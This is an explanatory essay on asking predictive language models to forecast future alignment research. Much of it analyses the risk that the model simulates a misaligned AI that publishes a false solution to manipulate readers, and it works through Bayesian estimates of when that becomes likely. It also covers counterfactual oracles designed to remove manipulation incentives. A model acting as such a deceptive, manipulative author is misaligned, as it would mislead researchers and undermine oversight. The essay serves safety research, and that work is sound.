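# Asking predictive models for future alignment research, and the risk that they simulate misaligned AI authors

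## What it means to ask a predictor for research that does not exist yet

Conditioning a predictive model is a proposed way to use AI to speed up AI safety research. A predictive model outputs its best estimate of what some source of data, such as the internet, would contain next. Conditioning it means giving it text or other observations to take as true, so that it predicts what would follow from them. The observation or described situation is called the condition. Under the proposal, people would supply a condition that points to a world where safety research is far ahead of ours, have the model write out what researchers there published, and use the results now.

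People would ask the predictor for alignment research. In an informal definition that appears in Princeton teaching slides, Sam Bowman describes the alignment problem as how to get AI systems with useful skills to apply those skills reliably to the things people want. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems much more capable than the people who build them, so a shortcut to the finished research would be useful.

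### Predicting what a camera shows

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use the example of a camera to explain such a model in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. The camera points at a diamond in a vault, and a system has learned to predict the next frames. The system needs to estimate things the frames never show, such as the wall that holds the camera up, because anything in the surroundings may later affect what reaches the lens. It also needs a model of how the camera turns the scene into frames. But it outputs only frames. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that shows the diamond still in place, the correct prediction is the same as if nobody had entered the vault.

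For a language model, the camera is the process that turns the world into training data. People write things, websites publish some of them, a program scrapes the pages, filters discard some, and software cuts the rest into tokens, the short fragments of text that the model reads and produces. A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A conversation that nobody wrote down is out of reach because it leaves no text to predict. The vault's video frames arrive in order, but a scrape of the internet mixes pages from many years, so a document's date is another hidden fact that the model has to estimate. Whether a model trained this way will really forecast a later date is a separate question.

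Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable model would imitate individual authors without modeling the rest of the world, since what people write depends heavily on what is happening around them. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant matters coarsely.

### Working backwards from an observation

A prompt, on this view, amounts to the news that a certain piece of text turned up in front of the camera. The model works back to the states of the world most likely to have produced that text, and then forward to what else would appear in those worlds. In symbols, with w for a possible world:

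P(continuation | condition) = Σ_w P(continuation | w, condition) × P(w | condition)

Here P(w | condition) is proportional to P(condition | w) × P(w), where P(w) is the probability the model gave to world w before seeing the condition. The formula gives a perfect predictor's answer. Training pushes a real language model towards that answer, though no language model runs through a list of worlds. The worlds are possibilities within the model's own estimate of how things might be, not parallel universes.

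*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses buried treasure to show that learning of a later event can change what we should believe about the past, even though the event did not cause what came before it. If someone finds treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. Similarly, a model given an outcome fills in a history that fits it. If someone supplies the start of a research project and the heading of a report from a year later, the model can write the report only by working out, at least roughly, what the researcher did in between.

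The model may fill in a different history from the one the asker had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues imagine giving a model the observation that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. But if it also had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it would have to explain the move some other way, perhaps by an earthquake.

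A predictor ranks possible explanations only by how likely they are. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) contrasts this with a system that optimises for a result. A predictor asked for a lot of paperclips describes someone going to a store to buy them. If a strong enough model were told that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and asked for the last public broadcast before the impact, it would account for how society had changed by then and how long before the strike communications would fail.

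### A claim to be right, and being right

All of these conditions are observation conditionals, meaning they specify what someone would see or write, which is only indirect evidence of the facts. An asker can tell the model that a paper claims to solve alignment but can't make the paper's correctness a condition, because the model can only be given observations, such as text saying the paper is correct. Suppose the model estimates that one such paper in a thousand would be sound. Reviews and endorsements can raise that share, since sound papers attract them more easily, but people could also write them about a mistaken paper. Observing an article at nytimes.com is stronger evidence of its source than seeing the words "New York Times" above a column of text, but someone can fake or mislabel a web address too.

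Hubinger and colleagues showed this difference in a small trial in their 2023 paper. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that, unfortunately, there is no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would have contained. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction to a full solution, with an outline of how the report would present it. The new label had changed the kind of document the model was predicting. Nobody could tell from the text whether the result was the model's best attempt at a solution or only its best guess at how such a report would open. The model had also gone through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent, which makes the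 result harder to interpret.

The difficulty would disappear if we had a method for extracting what the model represents as true, beyond what it predicts the camera will show. Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of finding such a method "eliciting latent knowledge", and the 2023 paper sets out what people could safely do with a predictor while it remains unsolved.

### Why predict the research instead of building an agent to do it

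In this literature, an agent is a system that picks actions to bring about some goal. People could try to build an agent to do alignment research, but they could trust its research only as far as they trusted its goals, and giving a capable agent the right goals is the problem that the research was supposed to solve.

Hubinger and colleagues think a pure predictor would be easier to get, because predicting the next observation is a simple objective and they expect training to instil simple objectives more dependably than complicated ones. This predictor would choose the most accurate output available, regardless of its consequences. It would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, unless it were predicting an agent that would do so. They concede that such a model is unsafe for planning, because people who always took the action with the happiest predicted camera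 footage could end up in a world where humans only look happy on camera. They hope that other uses, such as reading predicted research, won't require searching over actions in this way.

They had a practical reason as well. In early 2023 the prediction of text took up the vast majority of the computing that went into training the most capable language models, so anyone who could use a predictor safely would already be working with the strongest systems around. (How well "predictor" describes the models of late 2026 is less clear.)

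Jose is sympathetic to the approach but has doubts about both halves of this case. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might turn a powerful language model directly into an optimiser. If so, the safe kind of system is close to the dangerous kind. Some laboratory might also build a dangerous agent before any predictor becomes good enough to be worth asking. As a fallback, Jose suggests using weaker models for more modest work that requires no story about another world, such as criticising a research idea or expanding a draft into a full post.

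### The forms the request can take

The most modest request is for a copy of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on alignment, as it will look in five years. The model only has to assume that five years have passed and the site is still running. If the prediction is good, readers see the research five years early. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, dated 2050.

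Someone who thinks the field neglects a question can add evidence to the prompt that researchers have since turned to it. This assumes only a modest change in priorities, as happens in any field. They can also request a retrospective post in which researchers, five years later, explain what they wish they had worked on instead. The request requires little more than some hindsight, and it could show where a line of research goes wrong without anyone having to pursue it. People could run many such requests in parallel and compare the answers.

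*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) describes a more demanding condition, in which someone publishes an alignment solution and persons X, Y and Z approve it with high confidence. The model then has to predict a world where alignment has been solved, or at least where a proposed solution has convinced three good judges. The paper also describes how to prompt a language model with a condition this large. If the condition is that the world suddenly agrees to cooperate on alignment, users would invent the press statements, news articles and research publications that would be on that world's internet. They would put these at the start of the prompt and end it with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030" for the model to continue.

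A predictor asked for future alignment research returns only text. A treaty made in the predicted world doesn't help anyone here, and the skill of researchers there helps only as far as an instruction manual or a long interview can convey it. But the people in that world only need to write the solution down. Lucassen and Hubinger note that a plan that produced a written solution to alignment would be a great one to predict even if it ruined every chance of using the solution there, which would make it a terrible plan in reality.

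Another approach is to have the model simulate a superhuman alignment researcher, as Jose suggests. Jermyn (2022) gives an example prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models*. A character named Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and says she would like to help humans align AI, and a human researcher then interviews her. This works only if the model infers that the simulated author (the writer, human or AI, whose text it is in effect predicting) is as good as Alice claims to be, and her claim is weak evidence for that. Jermyn's list of possible speakers includes "Confused Alice", who is merely overconfident and happened to do well on the test questions.

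Jermyn therefore gives Alice a record of 132 theorems with her proofs. This makes it much more likely that she has real mathematical ability, but it cannot make her much better than the best humans, because the askers can include only proofs they already have. In the next version of the condition, Jermyn writes that Alice solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and that three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers confirmed her solutions. The askers do not see those proofs, but Jermyn suggests that they could begin the interview by asking her for some of them and check the answers themselves.

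The most extravagant request is set in an alternate history that Jermyn describes, in which humanity agrees in 2000 to ban research that makes machine learning more capable. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, computers can run only software that has passed inspection, and 2 percent of GDP goes to the alignment problem. These arrangements hold for two thousand years. In 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs that its methods work, and over the following century machine checkers and independent readers confirm it. The prompt ends where the contents of the textbook would begin. To continue it, the model has to treat as real both a political settlement that outlasts any on record and the eventual success of the alignment research.

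One commenter on Jermyn's post asked what a model could be simulating across such a span, whether molecules, people or whole economies. The commenter noted that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Perhaps a model could predict the contents of the textbook in a similarly direct way, though AlphaFold had many solved examples to learn from and this task has none. Jermyn grants that most of the exciting uses become much less plausible if the model does not stay accurate under any condition and over long stretches of time.

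### From oracles to language models

The idea grew out of work on oracles, AI systems that can act on the world only by answering questions. An oracle with a goal can still word its answers to advance that goal. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone and later scores it against the outcome. On all other occasions, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is I_E × R, where R is the accuracy score and I_E is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if not, so its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

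They tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits partly depended on the forecasts. One company would have made 6 without a public forecast, but it made 7.8 after the network publicly forecast 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones, because the network was predicting what the companies would make if no one saw its forecasts.

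Two years later, Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. One entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best Alignment Forum posts over some future period, and rewarding it for similarity to the posts that readers then voted to the top. Later versions of the forum request differ mainly in using a language model instead of a reward-seeking oracle.

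Language models gave the idea a new basis, since they learn from existing text and their training does not reward them for how readers react. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, called such models "multiverse generators" and built a tool for writing branching fiction with GPT-3. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that GPT is a simulator, which can produce characters from any of the older categories of AI but belongs to none of them. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains those categories: an agent pursues a goal unprompted, a genie follows orders and an oracle answers questions. Jose credits janus with the strategy of using such models for alignment research, and Johannes Treutlein, who published a related analysis in the same week of July 2022, credits Reynolds and McDonell with its main idea. Jermyn had posted before both of them, in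 answer to a question Hubinger had put online, and the post by Lucassen and Hubinger followed in September. Hubinger, Jermyn and Treutlein then wrote the 2023 paper with Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton. Its basic advice is to have the model predict the most useful things that humans would write.

The model may estimate that research so far ahead of its time was most likely written by an AI, perhaps a misaligned one, a worry that a reader of the contest entry had already raised in 2019. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. People who trusted the prediction and built what it described could then be carrying out that AI's designs.

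## Whether the model predicts the future or a present-day imitation of it

A model predicts a different author's writing depending on where and when the document appears to come from. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could belong to an April Fools' Day post or a serious request to a model. If the heading also includes the date 2050, the document could be any of at least four kinds, each with a different author.

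| How the model reads the document | Simulated author | What the asker gets |
|---|---|---|
| A real text from 2050 | A researcher or an AI system at work in 2050 | A forecast of later research |
| A counterfactual present, an altered version of today in which such a text exists | Whoever could have produced it today | Today's research, or a text with a strange origin |
| Fiction or parody | A present-day writer inventing a future | Something that sounds like a textbook |
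| Somebody's prompt | The person typing the request | A longer prompt |

One reason to doubt that the model predicts the real future is that its training text stops at a cutoff date, so any document in it with a later date is a story, a forecast, a joke or a mistake. A commenter on Johannes Treutlein's July 2022 analysis raised this as an objection to the whole idea. The commenter searched the discussion site LessWrong for writing "from the future", and the first result was a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". The commenter saw no reason why a prompt about an alignment textbook from a century ahead would produce anything but similar writing. Minerva, a Google model that had just surprised people with its mathematics, had learned from a great deal of good mathematical reasoning, but there is no comparable collection of people completely solving problems like alignment.

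Treutlein agreed that prompting alone probably wouldn't get such a textbook out of a model trained on human writing. If the date is only part of the prompt, nothing distinguishes a text written in 2030 from one written today by somebody pretending to live in 2030. Treutlein hoped to train a model that also takes in observations separately from the prompt. If the model was very powerful and treated those observations as true, asking for the textbook might work.

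Hubinger and colleagues are more open to the possibility that a model makes real forecasts. Training text comes from many different years, and developers may train a model on text up to 2021 and then train it further on text from 2022. A model could therefore give some probability to documents from after its cutoff. But if the "camera" it has learned, meaning its model of how text is collected from the world, has a fixed end date, it can't expect any text from 2050 and has to explain a heading with that date some other way.

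### Tests of how models treat later dates

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues guessed, from informal evidence, that the models of the time mostly produced counterfactual presents. In one GPT-3.5 trial, they first gave a document a future date, then relabelled it as an ARC technical report instead because further tests left them unsure that the date had any real effect. GPT-3.5 also tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when told to write from a later year.

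Hubinger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and varied the date. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when the text had no obvious clue to its year. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a story about Democrats' success in the midterms dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a story about snow in New York in July. These mistakes suggest that the model judges authenticity poorly in general, so its rejections of articles dated 2050 are weak evidence. They tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction.

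Newer models have since read real documents from after their training cutoff. Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was trained on text up to 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and accepted the date only once it could search the web. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the model was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI news, its reasoning described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". Jeff Kaufman's *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) collects more of this reasoning. Faced with search results about real events, the model variously took them for satire, a counterfactual scenario, a test of its abilities and a prompt for predictions. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but along the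 way it applied most of the wrong readings in the table to real reports from after its cutoff.

Gemini is an assistant, though, and its doubts seem to come largely from post-training. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* used 800 prompts to measure how often a model doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, using responses from a different model each time. The trained model still doubted the date when the responses came from another Gemini model, but not when they came from models outside the Gemini family. Training on just the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date was enough to pass on the doubt, yet removing those prompts from the Gemini-written set hardly reduced it. Gemini's disbelief is therefore poor evidence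 of how a base model would read a text from 2050.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a mismatch that is harder to blame on post-training. They gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the tense of the next verb. The first year for which present or future forms beat the past tense is the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models, it fell within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. They then told a small model, which they had trained to use a stated date, that the current year was each of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. Asked for the year, it gave the right one 94.6 percent of the time. Its verbs matched the stated year only 1.7 percent of the time, and the implied year never left the range 2019 to 2030.

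A document can therefore be dated 2050 but still use the grammar of the early 2020s, as a present-day imitation would. The measure is narrow, and the best of the other models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, matched the stated year 53.3 percent of the time. Larger models did not consistently do better. Among Google's Gemma models, the 4-billion-parameter version outperformed the 27-billion-parameter version.

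The date may also give a model very little information. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that models built to represent the meaning of text give future years very similar representations, probably because training text links few distinct events to those years. In *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), four models performed best for the present, and their performance fell more steeply towards the near future than towards the near past.

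### Making the date count

Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably train models to forecast even if models don't do so by default. One way is to supply the training text in order of date. At each step the model has to predict text later than any it has seen, so a request for next month's news is the same kind of task it was trained on. The method works on a small scale. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained first on text up to December 1999 and then, step by step, on later text.

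Time-ordered training assumes that skill at predicting over short gaps in time carries over to long ones. It can give the model many examples of short gaps but few of long ones, and the whole history of the web is only long enough for about one gap as long as the one from 2026 to 2050.

Developers could instead tag every document with its true date and web address. A story written today but set in 2050 would then carry today's date, and the model could learn to distinguish it from a document actually written in 2050. An asker could request a future Alignment Forum post by supplying the forum's address and a date in 2050. Hubinger and colleagues suggest placing the tags at random points in each document, an idea they credit to Reynolds and McDonell. An asker could then end any prompt with an opening tag and read the model's estimate of when and where the text appeared.

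The tags help only if the model treats them as reliable, so Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to never training on false ones. False tags in prompts are also a problem if the model has learned to predict any stream of text that looks familiar, but not if it has learned a camera that covers only its training data.

Sutradhar and Roger ran a close test of the idea in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents. They placed a metadata tag before most of the documents, stating a false fact that the document took for granted. Then they put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the tag as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86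 after training on 10,000.

So a model can learn to treat the information in a tag as part of its prior knowledge. The exception was facts dated after the model's cutoff, such as a physics discovery in March 2026, which the model more often attributed to the context it had been given on the harder tests. These facts are the closest match to a request for research from 2050. Sutradhar and Roger also warn that it may be harder to get more capable models to accept the information in a tag, because they have stronger expectations and are better at detecting conflicts.

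The two training methods may also interfere with each other. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares chronological with shuffled training and finds that knowing a document's year helps prediction much less within a chronological stretch. If all the text in that stretch comes from about the same time, the model gains little by using the date in the tag. A developer who used both methods could end up with a model that has learned to forecast but makes little use of tags.

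Users can also add observations that would be unlikely if the textbook were a parody. The prompt could show the textbook on several days, none of them April 1, along with detailed technical reviews, coverage in reliable newspapers and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who accept the solution. Hubinger and colleagues expect that enough of this evidence would rule out fiction.

The more improbable the collection of evidence, the more it looks like something a person put together to get a prediction out of a model. Training text already contains such prompts, so the model could be more likely to treat the collection as one. It might then add more items to the collection, or continue it as an entry in a database of prompts. Askers could use a second model to discard any condition it can distinguish from a real document. But some things are much easier to check than to fake,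 such as the factors of a very large number, so askers could never be sure they had removed every clue.

Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that recognises a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the prompt's contents were real. They don't know whether training will produce one, but they expect AI companies to work on the problem anyway, because a model that only extends its users' prompts is useless.

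### How well models forecast research

Even if a model treats 2050 as a real date, the quality of its answer depends on how well it can forecast research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gives a reason for optimism, which is that a model can learn research intuition from a vast number of papers, while people build it slowly through experience. Existing studies test a modest version of this skill by describing an experiment to a model and asking how it will turn out.

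Training on past results helps models forecast research success much better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked which idea in each of 11,488 pairs would do better on a benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 20.13 to 77.1 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so part of the gain may come from learning how to answer the question at all.

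*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs and had five leading models predict the new score after each change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49) and got the direction right for 82 percent of the ideas. The weakest, Kimi K3, reached an R² of 0.13. Every model underestimated large changes. When the real improvement was two standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2. An unsure forecaster ought to hedge like this, but it could be a problem for someone asking for a solution to alignment, because that would be a very large change.

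Forecasts improve when a model can see the results of similar experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 records of AI experiments from nine research settings. In five of these settings, they measured how well a model's ranking of untried changes agreed with the actual ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Giving the model earlier results from the same setting raised the average score from 0.506 to 0.774. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with earlier results beat the strongest without them. Raising a model's reasoning effort from low to maximum made much less difference.

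Nobody can supply experimental records from the 2040s. In the studies, the model also receives an idea and predicts a single step, whereas to predict a textbook from 2050 it would have to produce the ideas itself and predict decades of results that build on one another. As a crude illustration, a forecaster who is right 82 percent of the time on each of twenty independent steps gets all twenty right about 2 percent of the time. A predicted textbook could get the history wrong and still contain a sound idea, but then its date would be no reason to trust it.

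### Why the present is not simply the safer choice

Given these difficulties, a user might instead ask the model to predict a counterfactual present. Today's world probably has fewer powerful AI systems than the world of 2050, and so fewer dangerous authors. Hubinger and colleagues accept this advantage but object that a model predicting the present will show only what someone could plausibly do now. They add that even if the model could solve alignment, it would predict that today's researchers fail to solve it.

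The other problem is safety. A full solution to alignment is very unlikely to appear today, so a model conditioned on one has to infer some explanation for it. The explanation might be that a misaligned superintelligence already exists and has fooled everyone who endorsed the paper. It might also be more ordinary, such as a world like ours where alignment research has been further along for years, which would limit how strange the model's predictions became. Developers could also remove whatever in the training text makes the condition implausible, as long as the model did not start predicting the filter.

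Hubinger and colleagues do not favor either a present or a future date for the predicted research. A later date makes a finished solution more plausible, but it also leaves more time for someone in the predicted world to build a misaligned AI that could have written the solution.

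## Why the likeliest author may be a misaligned AI

Two separate inferences could lead a predictor to a misaligned author. As AI systems improve, excellent work becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. And if some AI would act to make the asker's condition come true, a condition that would otherwise be unlikely is evidence that such an AI exists. The first doesn't establish the second, because an AI can do excellent research without manipulating anyone.

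### From good work to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the first inference with chess. In 1990, someone who learned only that a game was exceptionally strong would have concluded that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. The moves might be the same, but by then computers could produce them far more often than any human.

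Bayes' rule, written with odds, separates the two things that matter here:

odds(AI author | quality) = odds(AI author) × P(quality | AI author) / P(quality | human author)

The first term on the right is the base rate, or how common AI authors are before considering the quality of the work. The fraction is how much more often AI authors reach that quality than human authors do. Hubinger and colleagues expected the base rate to grow because AI systems would write more of the internet, and the fraction to grow because they would write better.

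The base rate of AI authorship is now substantial. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, cite an estimate that AI generated 31.1 percent of the tokens in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. They also collected 1,559 peer reviews that scientific journals had published that autumn. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 770 of them as AI-generated, along with 30 of 120 new papers on language processing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) gives a higher figure, 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers at the end of 2025, but it counts papers with an excess of the words that language models favour. A paper can have that excess even if a model only polished its English.

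The change in the fraction is easiest to see in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In a few months of 2026, AI systems and people who relied heavily on AI solved dozens of these problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of them. In October, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so most of the results were general proofs.

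A reader who finds a proof of a famous conjecture dated late 2026 should therefore reason much as a chess player would have in 2022. As a rough illustration, if the base rate is the web figure of 31 percent and AI authors reach some standard ten times as often as human authors, then the odds that a text meeting that standard has an AI author rise from about 0.45 to 4.5, a probability of 82 percent.

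Alignment research may lag behind mathematics here. A computer can check a proof, and OpenAI's release included complete machine-checked certificates for 42 percent of the problems, but no program can confirm that a proposal for controlling a very capable AI would work. A predictor could reasonably treat humans as the more likely authors of alignment papers for some time after it had stopped doing so for proofs. But people most want to request research well beyond what human researchers have managed, and for that research the predictor would still have reason to expect an AI author.

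### Whether models draw the inference

Hubinger and colleagues found an early hint in GPT-3.5 that a model may come to predict an AI author. They gave GPT-3.5 only the heading "The future of AI" and had it choose the most likely next token at every step. It wrote a bland essay about lost jobs and malicious uses of the technology that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." They concluded that by the end of the essay, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author.

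They cautioned that the model's post-training may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI. When they put the words "This article was written by" straight after the heading, it supplied the name Sophia instead. So the model may have picked up on the quality of its own essay, or it may have learned that a byline at the foot of an article is typical of AI-written pages. The output had also changed by the time they tried to reproduce it. Because this is a single sample with several possible explanations, it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

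There is now much better evidence that models can tell who wrote a document. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models, none trained as detectors, one document at a time, with no web access, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 59 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 91 percent. Among the models that had a score for general ability, accuracy at this task correlated strongly with that score (r = 0.94).

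For alignment research, the source of the ideas matters more than the source of the wording. When a person had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, Fable 5.2 traced the ideas correctly 98 percent of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30 percent of the time. The ability is therefore recent and varies between models in the case that matters most to the argument.

Models also rarely identify which new AI wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead. Identifying an AI from 2050 would be even harder, because a predictor would have to infer what that author is like from the systems in its training text and from whatever people have written about future ones.

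Older studies found much less evidence of a related skill, recognising one's own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the ten models did poorly at this task, and several almost never named themselves as the author. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three earlier studies whose results conflict. These findings weaken the argument only slightly, because a model that attributes its own essay to another company's model has still inferred that an AI wrote it.

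A more serious gap is that all these models answered a direct question, while a predictor would have to make the inference unprompted and use it in writing the text. Post-training may also matter. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that a small Llama model recognised its own writing after post-training, while the base model did poorly.

One of Desai and colleagues' experiments partly closes the gap. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each. They then showed it the imitations and asked who had written them. Opus 5.5 had rated 166 of the users as familiar and had also identified them from real comments. It correctly named 74 of these users from at least one imitation. It correctly named none of the 149 users it had neither rated as familiar nor identified from real comments. So the information a model uses to recognise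 a writer also affects what it writes when it predicts that writer.

This can happen even when the prompt is short. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on each problem. At least one of the two was an author for 53 percent of the papers, compared with 12 percent when the model was given only five keywords. The opening of a predicted research paper gives a model about as much information as a title and abstract.

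### How an improbable condition points to manipulation

An AI author is not necessarily dangerous. A chess engine does not play to influence people who read the record of its games, and nothing suggests that the models behind the proofs of 2026 wrote them to influence anyone. But Hubinger and colleagues worry far more about AI authors than about human ones. They expect text by even very unusual humans to be fairly safe to read, but they are not confident that the same is true of text by AI systems, especially future ones.

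The main example is a request for a full solution to alignment dated one year from now. Researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment that soon. It is also unlikely that a powerful misaligned AI already exists and has published a false solution to manipulate whoever asks for one. But a good predictor has to compare the two possibilities, and the second may be more likely.

Lucassen and Hubinger quantify this comparison in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. They divide the worlds the model might predict into natural worlds, where no manipulative AI has shaped the observations, and worlds where one has. A manipulative AI is a misaligned AI that arranges what people in its world observe so that it can influence whoever reads the prediction, and thereby gain influence in the askers' world. They assume that this AI can work out what condition the askers will use and bring it about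 almost without fail.

Let x be the probability that the condition comes about in a natural world. In a manipulative world its probability is 1, by assumption. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds(manipulative | condition) = odds(manipulative) × 1/x

The prior odds on the right are those the model gave to a manipulative AI before it saw the condition. An asker who specifies something with a natural probability of 1 in 50 multiplies those odds by 50. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a manipulative AI exists:

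| Probability of the condition in a natural world | Odds of a manipulative AI after conditioning | Probability of a manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 to 1 | about 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 to 1 | about 99% |

The model's prior is the same in every row. The asker goes from being nearly safe to being almost certain to be manipulated just by requesting something less likely.

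Hubinger and colleagues add that a model can reason this way without any example of a malign superintelligence in its training text. It only has to represent the possibility that one exists, as any well-read person does. Since the condition raises whatever probability the model already gave that possibility, they expect models to predict such systems before anyone has built one. The predictor doesn't need to be superintelligent either. They compare it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and hundreds of such researchers could be a real threat.

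The calculation leaves out fiction, jokes and other people's prompts, which are all far more common than fraud by a superintelligence. So the 99 percent in the last row is the manipulative share of only those worlds in which the observations are what they seem. If an improbable condition leads the model to write fiction, the answer is useless but less dangerous than a manipulative one. But the askers want to exclude fiction, and the more they succeed, the more the likely author depends on the relative probability of the two kinds of world in the table.

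Adding evidence that the text is not fiction does not always make matters much worse. If researchers really had solved alignment, favourable reviews and newspaper coverage would probably follow, so including them in the prompt lowers x only a little more than the solution itself does. Incidental details, such as the laboratory, the month and the names of three reviewers, lower x more and don't improve the research. Lucassen and Hubinger advise people to think in specifics when they estimate how likely a plan is to work, and then to use the broadest condition that would still give them what they want.

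### The probability floor

The odds reach 1 to 1 when x equals the prior odds of a manipulative AI. This value is the probability floor, below which a condition is better explained by a manipulative AI than by natural events. For small priors, the floor nearly equals the prior probability, so a model that gives a manipulative AI a 1 in 1,000 chance has a floor of about 1 in 1,000.

The floor is a poor safety limit, because at the floor an asker has a 50 percent chance of reading a manipulative AI's work. The chance falls to 1 percent only when x is about 99 times the prior odds. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a 1 percent limit rules out any condition much less likely than 1 in 10.

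How improbable a condition an asker should accept also depends on how likely other strategies are to succeed. Lucassen and Hubinger's rule is never to use a condition whose probability is less than the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other strategy succeeds. Below that limit, this one prediction would be more likely to fail than the other strategy. If the other strategy has a 50 percent chance of success, the limit equals the floor. If it has a 90 percent chance, its odds are 9 to 1 and the limit is nine times higher. If it has a 10 percent chance, the limit is nine times lower. Lucassen and Hubinger don't recommend going near the limit, because that would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

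A prior of 1 in 1,000 may also be too low. Hubinger and colleagues think the figure could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor good enough for this work, because others may by then have built something as powerful. Uncertainty about what is happening inside other AI companies could be enough to make it high. The askers can't lower it by describing later events, since an AI that already exists could fake those too.

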